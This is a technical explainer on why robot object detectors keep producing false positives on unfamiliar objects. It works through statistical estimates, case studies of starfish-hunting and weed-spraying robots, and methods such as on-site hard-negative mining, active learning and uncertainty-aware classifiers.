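If any one encounter in the log had come last, it would have been new only if no other logged encounter was of the same kind. The share of encounters whose kind appears once in the log is therefore a fair estimate of *u*, the chance that the next encounter will be new. If 69 of 10,000 logged encounters are of kinds that appear once, *u* is about 0.69%.

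The estimate assumes that encounters are independent draws from a street that doesn't change. A robot that passes the same bins every morning violates this assumption, and an estimate of *u* from one route's log will be too low for another route. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind, for example whether open and closed parasols are the same kind.

### What ten times the data achieves

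How fast *u* falls depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose the kind at rank *k*, counting from the most common, makes up *c*/*k*² of all encounters. For the shares to add up to 1, *c* must be 6/π², or about 0.61.

After *n* encounters, the log will probably contain the kinds that it should include at least once on average, which are those with *nc*/*k*² ≥ 1. These are the ranks up to √(*cn*). All the rarer kinds together make up about *c*/√(*cn*) = √(*c*/*n*) of encounters. A fuller calculation, which allows for luck in which kinds appear, changes only the constant and gives

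*u* ≈ 0.69/√*n*.

Ten times the data therefore divides *u* by √10, or about 3.2.

| Encounters in the log | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new | New kinds met per day | Errors on them per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 0.69% | 35 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 219 | 0.22% | 11 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 0.069% | 3.5 | 0.17 |

As the robot's log grows, it includes more rare kinds of object. Developers who look through it will therefore find more and more kinds that appear only once, even while the robot's error rate is falling.

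The exponent of 2 is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

| How common the kinds are | Factor by which ten times the data cuts *u* |
|---|---|
| Share falls as 1/*k*^1.5 | 2.2 |
| Share falls as 1/*k*² | 3.2 |
| Share falls as 1/*k*³ | 4.6 |
| Each kind is half as common as the one before | 10 |
| 1,000 equally common kinds, log grows from 1,000 to 10,000 | about 8,100 |

In the first three rows the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds together make up a substantial share of encounters. Developers often improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this may never make a vehicle safe if the surprises come from a heavy tail, because each fix removes a surprise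 that was unlikely to recur anyway.

Suppose the delivery fleet has 100 surprises a year. If they come from 10 kinds of object that each cause 10 surprises, the developers can fix all of them within a year or so. If they come from 100,000 kinds that each appear about once every 1,000 years, fixing the 100 kinds seen this year prevents only 0.1% of next year's surprises.

The 1/*k*² example lies between these extremes. Suppose the delivery robot's developers start with no data and add every new kind to the negatives as soon as the robot meets it. With 5,000 encounters a day, the robot meets about 1,870 new kinds in its first year, 770 in its second and 300 in its tenth. If 5% of these kinds cause a false positive, the robot makes 93 errors in the first year, 39 in the second and 15 in the tenth. The errors never stop, as the Oxford group predicted, but they become much rarer.

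Sharing data across a fleet also reduces errors. If 100 robots immediately shared every new kind they met, together they would meet only 10 times as many new kinds in a year as a single robot would, so each would make a tenth as many first-time errors as it would alone.

### When the street itself changes

All of these figures are based on a fixed set of kinds, but Grimmett and colleagues described a robot's surroundings as "continually evolving". Their example was a parked car, which looks very different as the weather or time of day changes. Sünderhauf and colleagues gave the examples of the change from summer to winter and an office during and after working hours.

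These changes repeat, so developers can cover them by collecting data for long enough. The developers who photographed one summer could continue until the next, and their negatives would then include snowmen. Other changes introduce objects that did not exist when the developers collected their data, so the negatives cannot include them. For example, a council may install a new type of bollard, a company may launch a new scooter, or a shop may order mannequins of a new design.

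One-way change sets a lower limit on *u*. If one encounter in 10,000 is with a kind that appeared after the last training run, *u* can't fall below 0.01%, however many old photographs the developers add. For the delivery robot, this means at least 183 encounters with new kinds a year and, with *m* at 5%, about nine false positives. To lower this limit, the developers have to collect recent data more often.

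### Errors that persist but become tolerable

The Oxford argument supports the conclusion that some errors will remain, but it doesn't establish how often they will occur. The phrase "never eliminate" fits one error a week as well as one a century. Whether the remaining errors are too many depends on their rate and on the consequences of each one. If the delivery robot stops for five seconds at each of its 15 false positives in the tenth year, it loses 75 seconds. The same number of errors would be much more serious if each one made a car brake hard in fast traffic.

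The third premise is also weaker for robots in restricted places. A robot in a locked warehouse might meet only 1,000 kinds of object, and if they are about equally common, 10,000 encounters will cover almost all of them. Farms also differ in how much variety a robot meets. *DeepWeeds* (Olsen, Konovalov et al., 2018) describes cropland as a simple setting for recognising weeds, because the land is often flat, the vegetation is uniform and the light is controlled. Its own work was on rangeland, where many native plants grow among the weeds at varying distances and in mixed light and shade.

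But keeping a robot within a fixed area limits the objects it meets only if someone controls what enters that area. The delivery robot could use the same six streets for years and still meet new things that people carry, wear, park or throw away there. Even in the warehouse, suppliers change their packaging. The objection is therefore strong for closed sites, where a robot can also learn the background on site, but weak for pavements.

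Broad pretraining may be a better answer to the Oxford group, which trained its classifiers on a few hundred examples in 2013. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a very large and varied set of images. Such a network may tell a parasol from a person even if the detector's negatives never included parasols. This lowers *m* rather than *u*. With a 1/*k*² tail, reducing *m* tenfold prevents as many errors as collecting 100 times as much data.

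However, pretraining has not brought *m* close to zero, since open-vocabulary detectors and SAM 3 still reported many objects that weren't there. Pretraining probably helps least with objects that closely resemble the target, and these objects cause many of the errors in the field.

### Robots that hunt starfish

The best evidence would be a log of every false positive a robot made over months of work. The public record on starfish robots is less complete, but it covers a long period and a difficult background. COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), looks for crown-of-thorns starfish and kills them by injecting bile salts. An early version of its detector recognised the starfish by their spiky texture and reached only about 65% accuracy. Improving on that was difficult, partly because some corals are spiky too, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts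 Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*.

IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015) reported that machine learning had raised accuracy to "well over 99%", and QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives 99.4%. A reef manager can't work out from these figures alone how many corals the robot will inject by mistake, because that also depends on how many corals it examines for each starfish. If the detector mistook 0.6% of corals for starfish and the robot examined 200 corals per starfish, it would make an average of 1.2 false injections for every starfish.

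To guard against this risk, the researchers watched early trials through the robot's cameras and approved each injection, and only later let it work alone, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Feras Dayoub, who developed the detector, said in Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) that the goal was to avoid any false positives. Gizmodo Australia reported that the robot photographs animals it can't identify with certainty, so that a person can check them and the detector can learn from them. With this procedure, training continues at sea, and the researchers accept more missed starfish in exchange for fewer false injections.

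Nearly a decade later, *Efficient underwater ecological monitoring with embedded AI* (2025) still described high false-positive rates and missed detections as common in starfish detection. Its own detector had a precision of 0.927, so about one detection in 14 was wrong. This figure can't be compared directly with COTSbot's accuracy, because accuracy and precision measure different things and the test images differed.

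The towed sled provides better evidence about adding data, because Bainbridge's group tested successive versions of its detector on the same images. A person on the boat controls the sled's height above the reef, so it isn't an autonomous robot. The group trained the first version only on public images taken with other equipment, then added images from the sled's own cameras in three rounds.

| Version | Labelled starfish in training | F1 per image | F1 per starfish |
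|---|---|---|---|
| Public images only | 26,014 | 64.2% | 84.1% |
| January 2022 | 30,219 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| June 2023 | 31,757 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| November 2024 | 34,218 | 87.2% | 91.7% |

The first round added 16% more labelled starfish, but it removed 42% of the gap between the per-image score and 100%. Images from the right cameras evidently helped far out of proportion to their number. The last round added about 2,500 starfish and removed 16% of the remaining gap. Over all three rounds, the gap shrank by almost two thirds, from 35.8 points to 12.8. The added images also contained starfish, so better negatives explain only part of the gain.

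An F1 score of 87% can still mean many false alarms. If precision and recall were both 87%, the detector made about 130 false detections in the 1,499 test images. The sled took 640,135 images in 50.8 hours of towing, or about 12,600 an hour. At the same rate, the detector would make about 1,100 false detections an hour. That would be about 66 separate events an hour if each false detection persisted for as long as a starfish usually stays in view. The true number could be much lower, because the test images may have been unusually hard. In the field, a crew member checks detections on a tablet, and later training uses these checks.

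The same system also looks for feeding scars, the white patches that starfish leave on coral, but more data helped less here. The F1 score rose from 20% to 40% when the number of labelled scars grew from 757 to 13,281, then stayed at 40% with 16,321. Most of the errors were false positives on coral that was white for other reasons, such as disease or grazing fish. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest in one place that more images will solve the problem, and in another that it will probably take more sophisticated methods as well. The unchanged score is weak evidence for the second view, since the last increase in data was only 23%. But trained observers also struggle to tell these scars from other white patches, so some images may not contain enough information to distinguish them. White coral from disease is a known unknown, but adding more of it to the negatives won't help the detector where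 the disease looks the same as a scar.

The sled's surroundings will also become more varied if reef managers use it more widely. Surveys for starfish control concentrate on priority reefs, but *Operationalizing the Crown-of-thorns starfish and coral monitoring design plan* (Lawrence, Gladish and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular monitoring at 66 reefs chosen to represent the whole Great Barrier Reef. Lawrence's team tried out the sled at 18 reefs in early 2025. On reefs that its training images don't cover, the detector may meet unfamiliar corals and water conditions. Bainbridge's group already expects to keep labelling images for conditions in which the detector does poorly, such as deep water and poor light.

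### Native plants that look like weeds

Olsen's group collected the DeepWeeds images to train a robot that sprays weeds on Australian rangeland. The dataset has 17,509 photographs from eight sites. Of these, 9,106 belong to a negative class that contains everything except the eight target weeds. The group explained that they could not collect images of all plant life, so they put all other plants into this one class. They aimed for equal numbers of weed and negative images at each site, so that a classifier couldn't use the scenery to recognise a weed.

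Olsen and colleagues' better network, ResNet-50, classified 97.6% of the negative images correctly, a higher share than for any of the weeds. They called this surprising, given how varied the negative class is. The network labelled the other 2.4%, about 220 images, as weeds. In every example they showed, the native plant closely resembled the weed. They called such false positives "unavoidable" but "few and far between".

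These errors would be frequent on a moving robot. The planned robot drives at 10 km/h and photographs a strip of ground every 28 cm, or about 10 times a second. On ground without weeds, an error rate of 2.4% means a needless spray about every four seconds, or 7,000 in an eight-hour day. Unlike the delivery robot's frames, these images barely overlap, so the errors are mostly separate events. Whether 7,000 needless sprays are too many depends on the alternative. They would cover 2.4% of the weed-free ground, whereas spraying the whole field would cover all of it.

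DeepWeeds reports a test on photographs rather than on a working robot. The group took the photographs with a separate camera unit built to match the robot's and divided them at random into training and test sets, so both sets include the same eight sites. The test therefore contains few new backgrounds, and the error rate could be higher at a new site. For the same reason, most of the errors probably involve familiar kinds of plants that look like weeds. The Oxford argument is mainly about unfamiliar objects, but errors on familiar ones persist too. The network also labelled more than 3% of the weeds as negatives. The group attributed this to the variety of plants in the negative class, but did not test that explanation. They recommended training a separate model for each location.

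### Cameras that never move

Fixed cameras, though not robots, show what happens when a detector processes images of the same background for months. Ecologists use MegaDetector to find animals, people and vehicles in photographs from camera traps, which are usually triggered by motion. If a rock or branch in front of a camera looks enough like an animal, the detector can report it in thousands of photographs. MegaDetector's developers provide a tool that finds detections repeated in nearly the same position, so that a person can reject them all at once.

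Such a camera has thousands of false positives if each image is counted separately, but they all have one cause. The tool works because the camera stays still. A robot would need to know its own position accurately to recognise that today's "pedestrian" is in the same place as yesterday's. The repeated detections don't show why the rock scores so highly. It may be unlike anything in the training negatives, or it may really look like a resting animal at that distance.

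Schools that use gun detectors have the opposite problem, because the target almost never appears. If a school district had 1,000 cameras that each analysed 10 frames a second for eight hours a day, a rate of one false positive per billion frames would produce about 50 false positives in a 180-day school year, and probably no real guns would appear.

In October 2025, such a system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was holding a crumpled snack bag. District security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student. Omnilert, which makes the system, said it had worked as intended by passing a possible weapon to people for checking. The system may have made this error because its training negatives included too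 few hands holding shiny, crumpled objects, but this is an inference. Alternatively, the bag may have looked so much like a gun from that angle that more negatives would not have helped.

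## Learning the background of the robot's own workplace

If the delivery robot works on the same six streets every day, its developers could collect negatives on those streets instead of from the whole world, so that the training density *b*(*x*) comes close to *d*(*x*), the density of the non-objects on its route. The robot's camera already records the images, but it is hard to tell which of the robot's detections were wrong without paying someone to check them all.

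### Experience-Based Classification

Hawke, Gurău and colleagues (2015), in *Wrong Today, Right Tomorrow*, automated this decision for a car that drove around Oxford. Hard-negative mining normally ends when training ends, and they continued it for as long as the detector was in use. Their method, Experience-Based Classification, repeats four steps:

1. The detector runs on the camera images and reports every region that scores above its threshold.
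2. A scene filter checks each detection against a 3D map. The car knows its position on the map, so the filter can work out where the ground appears in the image. It rejects detections that don't touch the ground, then estimates the real size of the others and rejects those that are too large or too small to be a person.
3. A memory bank stores the rejected detections as negatives. They are all hard negatives, because the detector had scored them as pedestrians.
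4. After each outing, the program retrains the detector on the original training set plus everything in the memory bank.

Neighbouring frames show almost the same things, so the group took one random frame from each second of driving and kept at most the ten highest-scoring rejected detections from each frame. A ten-minute drive can therefore add as many as 6,000 negatives. The group weighted the negatives to keep the original balance between the two classes.

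The filter works because it uses information that the detector lacks. A dark shape in an upstairs window can look exactly like a pedestrian, but it isn't on the ground. But a closed parasol, like most mannequins and snowmen, stands on the ground and is about as tall as a person, so it passes both checks and never enters the memory bank.

In a forerunner of this work, *Learning on the Job*, Gurău, Hawke and colleagues (2014) compared the filter with human labels. They used 70% of a labelled drive for training and the rest for testing, then ran six rounds of mining with each method. The two methods performed similarly, and the first round improved results greatly. Human labellers would have caught parasols and the filter would not, so either such objects caused few of the errors on that drive or the simple detector could not learn to reject them.

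### The test in Oxford

For the 2015 test, the group started with a linear classifier trained on 1,237 pedestrians and 12,180 negatives from a public dataset. They had already run ten rounds of ordinary hard-negative mining on that dataset, so any further gain had to come from the new images. They then trained three versions, each on four unlabelled drives, and tested them on a labelled 2 km drive through North Oxford in January.

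| Training drives | Distance | Images | Effect on average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Oxford, January | 8.5 km | 38,605 | Largest gain |
| North Oxford, May | 5.4 km | 22,720 | Smaller gain |
| Central Oxford, August | 26.9 km | 115,262 | No gain |

The January version improved over its first three drives and got very slightly worse after the fourth. Average precision stayed below 0.36 throughout, so the detector was still weak even though the method had improved it.

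Hawke and colleagues concluded that both place and season matter. The January and May drives followed the same route, which supports the claim about season. The evidence for place is weaker, because the Central Oxford drives differed from the test in season as well as route. The result also shows that more data can't make up for a poor match, since the Central Oxford drives supplied three times as many images as the January drives but did not help.

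The group also trained a single detector on all twelve drives in order. Its average precision rose as it trained on the January drives, then fell substantially as the May and August drives were added. The January negatives were still in the memory bank, but by the end they probably made up only about a fifth of all negatives.

Dilution alone should not make a detector far too confident. If a fifth of the negatives match the route, *b*(*x*) is at least a fifth of *d*(*x*) for every appearance, so the detector's odds that a non-object is a person are at most five times too high. If parasols are missing from the training set, its odds that a parasol is a person could be 1,000 or more times too high. Dilution can still reduce recall somewhat, because pedestrians who resemble things found only in Central Oxford will score too low. But this calculation assumes an ideal classifier, and a linear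 one may be unable to reject so many different backgrounds while still accepting pedestrians.

### How large a place one detector can learn

Hawke, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *What Makes a Place?*, tested how much background such a classifier can handle. They drove a 1 km loop in Oxford twice in a row and labelled every pedestrian. They trained a separate detector for each image, using hard negatives from the nearest frames on the same lap. On the other lap, the car used the detector from the point closest to its position.

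| Frames used to train each detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None from the route (generic detector) | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.689 |
| 100 | 0.689 |
| 1,000 | 0.450 |
| About 4,100 (the whole lap) | 0.305 |

At the car's average speed, 100 frames cover about 22 metres of road. The simple detector, trained with negatives from such a short stretch, beat a neural network that scored 0.588 and needed far more computing power. It did worse than the generic detector when its negatives came from the whole lap. The group attributed this to the linear classifier's limited capacity to separate pedestrians from so many kinds of background. Even a detector trained on all the images from both laps, including the test images, could not separate the two classes.

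Limited capacity probably also explains much of the loss from pooling in the 2015 test. Modern networks have far more capacity, so developers have less reason to train a separate detector for every street. For example, the starfish detector on the towed sled kept improving as its developers pooled images from successive rounds.

A "place" can also be defined by appearance rather than location. When the group trained each detector on the 100 frames that looked most similar, average precision was again 0.689, even though some frames came from as far as 400 metres away. A robot could therefore choose a detector by how the street looks, which may help when the weather or season changes.

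The figure of 0.689 is a best case because the group used human labels to find the hard negatives, and the second lap came right after the first, so the light and most of the parked cars were the same. They described the result as an upper bound for this kind of classifier.

### Detections that last for one frame

A robot without a map can look for false positives in its own video. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) noticed that false detections often appear in one frame and vanish in the next, while a detector usually finds a real person in several consecutive frames. Their program tracks the image patch of each detection with a confidence above 0.8 into the neighbouring frames. If the detector finds nothing at the tracked position, the program treats the original detection as a hard negative.

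The group collected 40 driving and walking videos from YouTube. Retraining with frames mined from these videos lowered a pedestrian detector's miss rate, averaged over a range of false-positive rates, from 23.8% to 18.8%. Longer training on the old data lowered it only to 22.4%. Robot developers could apply the same method to their own recordings.

Other detectors gained less. A stronger pedestrian detector made fewer false positives but also found fewer people. For faces, Faster R-CNN's average precision rose by only 0.002 to 0.003, about as much as it did with longer training on the old data. RetinaNet's average precision fell slightly, and Jin and colleagues suspected that the cause was its focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples with wrong labels.

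The method would also mishandle the parasol, which may stay in view for 100 frames. The program labels steady detections as real pedestrians and adds them to the training set whenever the same frame contains a brief detection. Retraining could therefore make the detector more confident that parasols are people.

*Mobility Helps Learning* (2026) offers a possible way around this. It describes an agent that views the same object from several positions and uses the differences between its predictions to choose and weight its training data. If the detector recognised the parasol correctly from two metres away, the robot could use that view to correct its predictions from earlier ones. Most of the tests were on classification, but one adapted the classifying part of Faster R-CNN.

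### A second sensor as the teacher

Two sensors are less likely to make the same mistake. In *Factorized Spatio-Temporal Convolutions for Human Pose Estimation from Planar Lidar*, Arreghini, Nava and colleagues (2026) used a service robot with a camera that covers 65 degrees and laser scanners that cover the full circle. The scanners measure distances in a flat plane near the floor, where clutter can look like a person. Within the camera's view, a body-tracking program labels each laser ray as "person" or "no person". A network learns from these labels and applies what it learned in all directions.

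The group started with a network trained on another robot's scans, then simulated three days of work in a new setting by dividing their recordings into three parts.

| Training on the new robot's data | Average precision | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 13.5% |
| Day 1 | 24.5% | 51.6% |
| Days 1 and 2 | 40.2% | 65.1% |
| Days 1 to 3 | 52.6% | 79.4% |

Precision rose nearly sixfold without any manual labelling. Some of this gain came from adapting to different scanners, and the new data included people as well as background. The test recordings also came from a laboratory that had supplied much of the training data, though they were made on different days.

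The delivery robot could reverse the roles and use a laser scanner to correct its camera. At ankle height, a closed parasol is one stationary pole, while a pedestrian usually has two moving legs.

### Asking a person about a few images

A person can correct errors that every automatic check misses, but only if the robot shows them the images containing those errors. Choosing which images to have labelled is called active learning. *Episode-Based Active Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dayoub, Sünderhauf and Corke, 2017) adapts it to robots, which see new images during each mission and can't go back for those they didn't save. After each mission, or "episode", the robot selects the images its classifier was most uncertain about, a person labels them, and the program updates the classifier.

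The test simulated nine episodes of 5,000 images each with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so it involved neither a robot nor a detector. The best strategy used 74% of the images and reached 81.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 80.5% from training on all of them.

A robot that asks only about uncertain cases will miss errors its detector makes with high confidence. The simplified detector gave the parasol a confidence of almost 1, so such a robot would never ask about it.

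Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection*, looked for contradictions between a detector's outputs instead. If the detector reports a mug from one position but not after the robot takes a step, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Their program counts such mismatches in the area that both images show. It sends the robot towards places where it predicts many mismatches, picks the 60 images with the most, groups similar ones together, and selects 20 to be labelled.

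The group tested this in ten simulated houses, with ten rounds of 400 steps and 20 labelled images. The method gave higher final accuracy than choosing images at random, by uncertainty or by number of detected objects. The group repeated the comparison with images from a four-legged Spot robot in a single room with eight kinds of object. Their method again gave the highest accuracy, but by a smaller margin over random choice. An open-vocabulary detector generated draft labels for this test, and a person corrected them.

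The budget limited the number of images, though, not the number of boxes drawn on them. In the simulated houses, the chosen images contained about 53 objects per round, compared with 14 for random images. This gave the detector more examples to learn from, but would have given a human annotator more work. The extra examples can't be the whole explanation, because choosing images by their number of detected objects gave 103 objects per round but worse results.

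If the detector mistakes a parasol for a person from every position, there is no contradiction, so this method would miss the error too. The delivery robot's developers could catch such errors by also checking some detections at random. If one detection in ten were a parasol, a random sample of 50 would include at least one 99.5% of the time.

### When the filter rejects a real pedestrian

Any automatic check will sometimes reject a real person, and retraining then teaches the detector to ignore people who look similar. The Oxford filter uses the point where the bottom of the bounding box meets the ground to estimate a person's distance, so it makes mistakes when something hides the feet.

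Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away behind a planter that hides the lowest 0.4 metres. For a camera at height *H*, the lowest visible point lines up with a point on the ground *H* / (*H* − 0.4) times as far away as the pedestrian. The filter overestimates the height of the visible 1.3 metres by the same factor.

| Camera height | Estimated distance | Estimated height |
|---|---|---|
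| 1.5 m (on a car) | 13.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 m (on the delivery robot) | 50 m | 6.5 m |

The filter accepts this person when the camera is on a car, but on the delivery robot it rejects the person as implausibly tall and stores the image as a negative. A filter that works well on a car could therefore seriously corrupt the training negatives on a knee-high robot, unless the robot measures distance directly.

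A small number of such mistakes can be enough to stop the robot from reporting half-hidden people. Suppose these people make up 1% of the positives and, because of the filter, 1% of the negatives. With ten negatives for every positive, the correct confidence for a half-hidden person falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The mistake is also hard to discover, because the robot then has no detections of these people to check.

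Hawke and colleagues warned that rejecting valid detections could lead to "semantic drift", a gradual change in what the detector treats as a pedestrian. They did not count how many real pedestrians their filter rejected. The detector's miss rate fell over the first three drives, so the benefit of the correct rejections outweighed the harm from any wrong ones. But when they also used the filter to check the detector's output, precision dropped slightly at high recall. Removing only false positives can't lower precision, so the filter probably removed some real pedestrians too.

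Jin's group measured this kind of error by checking 328 of their mined pedestrian "negatives" by hand. Of these, 244 were correct, 21 were unclear, and 63 (19%) were real pedestrians. For faces, the share was only 3%. Detections of real people probably flicker most when the people are small or half hidden, and losing these examples harms a detector most.

*Co-training for On-board Deep Object Detection* (2020) avoids the problem by taking negatives only from human-labelled images. This is safer, but the detector doesn't learn from the new background that a robot records on its route. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* that the effect of leaving objects unlabelled in driving images depends on the object's class.

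### Drift when a detector labels its own images

The risk is greater in self-training, where the detector's own output supplies the labels. *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units* (2024) explains that some false positives have enough confidence to pass the threshold and become labels for the next round of training, which makes the detector more likely to repeat them. The paper's remedy was to train the detector again on manually labelled data after each round.

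*DESA-TTA* (Belal, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) adapted YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, to new images using two copies of it. A "teacher" labels each new image, a "student" trains on those labels, and the teacher's weights then move a little towards the student's. This raised AP50 from 29.4 to 36.5 on drawings from comics, but lowered it from 22.0 to 20.3 on BDD100K, a much longer series of driving images.

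The group attributed the loss to errors that built up over the longer series. To correct this, they moved the student's weights up to 3.5% of the way back to their original values after each update, and adjusted how fast the teacher follows the student. AP50 on the driving images then rose to 27.8. Learning on site without labels can work, but a method that succeeds on a short test may fail on a longer one. Even the longer series was made of separate images from one dataset, so it doesn't show what happens on a robot after months of work.

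Labels from an independent source reduce the problem. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on their own labels sometimes improved at first and then got worse, and that labels from a separate, larger model gave better results. The independent source can be a poor detector itself. In a radar experiment from *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026), a model of the background found at most 1.65% of the targets by itself, but detectors trained with its labels found at least 91%.

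This is an argument for the Oxford scene filter, which is also a poor detector but relies on different evidence. Experience-Based Classification also adds only negatives, so a parasol that passes the filter remains an error but doesn't become a training example of a pedestrian.

### Forgetting old streets and meeting changed ones

A detector that trains on new images can lose what it learned from old ones. Dayoub's group measured an accuracy of 81.0% when the program finished by training on all the images selected so far, and 76.7% when it used only those from the latest episode. They assumed that forgetting caused the difference. *SHIFT* (2022) found a similar trade-off in simulated driving, with a network that labels every pixel. The learning rate that worked best for the new conditions also caused the largest drop in performance on the original ones.

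The simplest protection is to keep the old images and retrain on everything, as Crassous's group did in every round. Experience-Based Classification also keeps its old negatives, but its linear classifier could not use them all well. Hawke and colleagues left open when a robot should discard data. With a modern network, storage and training time are more likely than the network's capacity to limit how much data can be kept. The delivery robot's developers should therefore keep last winter's images of snowmen in the training set through the summer.

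Keeping old images doesn't help when the street changes. A detector for one site can come to rely on unchanging scenery. *Detection and Identification of Penguins Using Appearance and Motion Features* (2026) reports that a detector trained on video from a fixed camera often missed penguins in front of backgrounds that differed from its training images. Hawke, Bewley and Posner warned that their place-dependent detectors would probably produce false positives if a scene changed substantially, but they tested only on a lap driven straight after the first. The Oxford experiments came closest to measuring such a change in the comparison of January with May. The detector trained in May still outperformed the generic one in January, so some of what it had learned about the street carried over from one season to another.

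Even in a small workplace, learning on site can stop a robot from repeating an error on a new kind of object, but it cannot prevent the first one. If the delivery robot mistakes a new advertising figure for a person twice a day, retraining every night might cut the errors from 730 a year to two. This assumes that one night's images are enough and that something other than the detector recognises the mistake. The Oxford filter would not recognise it if the figure were life-sized and stood on the pavement.

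## Making the detector uncertain about unfamiliar inputs

Grimmett and colleagues concluded in 2013 that even if a detector will always make some errors, its developers can try to make it less confident when it is wrong. They called a classifier introspective if it is confident when right and uncertain when wrong. With such a classifier, the delivery robot could slow down for a parasol that scores 0.6, look again from closer up and drive on. If the parasol scored almost 1, the robot would have no reason to look again.

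Introspection matters even more when a detector misses something. In an example from the 2013 paper, five classifiers labelled the same traffic light as background. Three did so with high confidence and two with considerable uncertainty, so only the two uncertain ones would have given a car a reason to check.

### Normalised entropy

The Oxford group measured uncertainty with normalised entropy. If a classifier gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_c to *c* classes, its normalised entropy is

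*H* = −(*p*₁ × log_c *p*₁ + … + *p*_c × log_c *p*_c).

This is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and 1 when all classes are equally probable. For a pedestrian detector with two classes, some values are:

| Confidence that it is a pedestrian | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.01 |

With two classes, the entropy depends only on the confidence, so calculating it gives no extra information about whether the detector is wrong. A more introspective detector has to produce different confidences.

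### One boundary or many

Support vector machines and boosting, two standard methods in 2013, settle on a single boundary between the classes. Many other boundaries would fit the training data about as well, and they may disagree about inputs far from that data. The Oxford group preferred classifiers that average over all plausible boundaries *m*, weighted by how well each one fits:

P(pedestrian | *x*) = sum over *m* of P(pedestrian | *x*, *m*) × P(*m* | training data).

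Suppose the simplified detector, which measures how tall and narrow a shape is (*x*), also measures how brightly coloured it is (*y*). Everything in its training photographs was dull, with *y* = 0, so the data don't show whether bright colours make a pedestrian more or less likely. Three boundaries with log-odds of 4*x*, 4*x* + 4*y* and 4*x* − 4*y* fit the data equally well. If the robot meets a bright orange bollard with *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, the three boundaries give confidences of 0.98, almost 1 and 0.0003 that it is a pedestrian, which average 0.66. Averaging raises the normalised entropy from 0.13 with the first boundary alone to 0.92.

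Averaging over these three boundaries still gives a dull parasol at *x* = 5 a confidence of almost 1, because all three do. A Gaussian process classifier, the group's preferred method, averages over a much wider range of boundaries. In the classifier's usual non-linear form, the boundaries can curve, so some may pass between pedestrians and parasols, and the confidence returns towards 0.5 far from all training examples. A random forest applies the same idea more roughly, by averaging the votes of many decision trees (500 in the Oxford tests), each trained on a random part of the data.

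### Road signs absent from training

In 2016, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell "stop" signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, using 200 pictures of each. All seven correctly classified another 400 pictures of these signs. The researchers then showed them five kinds of sign that were not in the training data, such as "keep left" and "roadworks ahead". Every answer had to be wrong, so an introspective classifier should have been uncertain. The researchers repeated the test 40 times for each kind of sign, with different training and test pictures.

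The table gives the range of mean entropies over the five unseen signs. The other columns give F1 scores from separate detection tests.

| Classifier | Entropy on unseen signs | F1, traffic lights | F1, pedestrians | F1, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 0.01–0.06 | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.18–0.71 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 0.41–0.64 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
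| Random forest | 0.39–0.90 | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.57–0.93 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.55–0.93 | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.54–0.93 | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |

On one unfamiliar sign, the mean entropy was 0.019 for LogitBoost, a boosting method, and 0.776 for the sparse Gaussian process, which saves computation by keeping only the most informative 40% of its training examples. These values correspond to confidences of about 0.998 and 0.77 in the wrong answer. Both methods had perfect precision and recall on the two known signs, so those scores did not reveal this difference.

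The seven classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h speed limit, which the group attributed to that sign's resemblance to "lorries prohibited". In the 2013 version of the experiment, the non-linear Gaussian process had a mean entropy of only 0.259 on one unfamiliar sign, compared with 0.255 for the non-linear support vector machine. Averaging over boundaries therefore made little difference for that sign.

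### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

For the detection tests, the group added a background class made of random background patches. The other training data were a few hundred examples each of traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars in a German city. Most classifiers had similar F1 scores, but the random forest did much worse on pedestrians and cars.

The classifiers differed more in how confident they were in their errors than in how many errors they made. Support vector machines and LogitBoost made many of their errors with low entropy, whereas the Gaussian processes made most of theirs with high entropy but were also less certain about many correct answers. The random forest was uncertain about nearly everything because its trees rarely came close to a unanimous vote, so a robot that looked again whenever the forest was uncertain would do so for almost every object.

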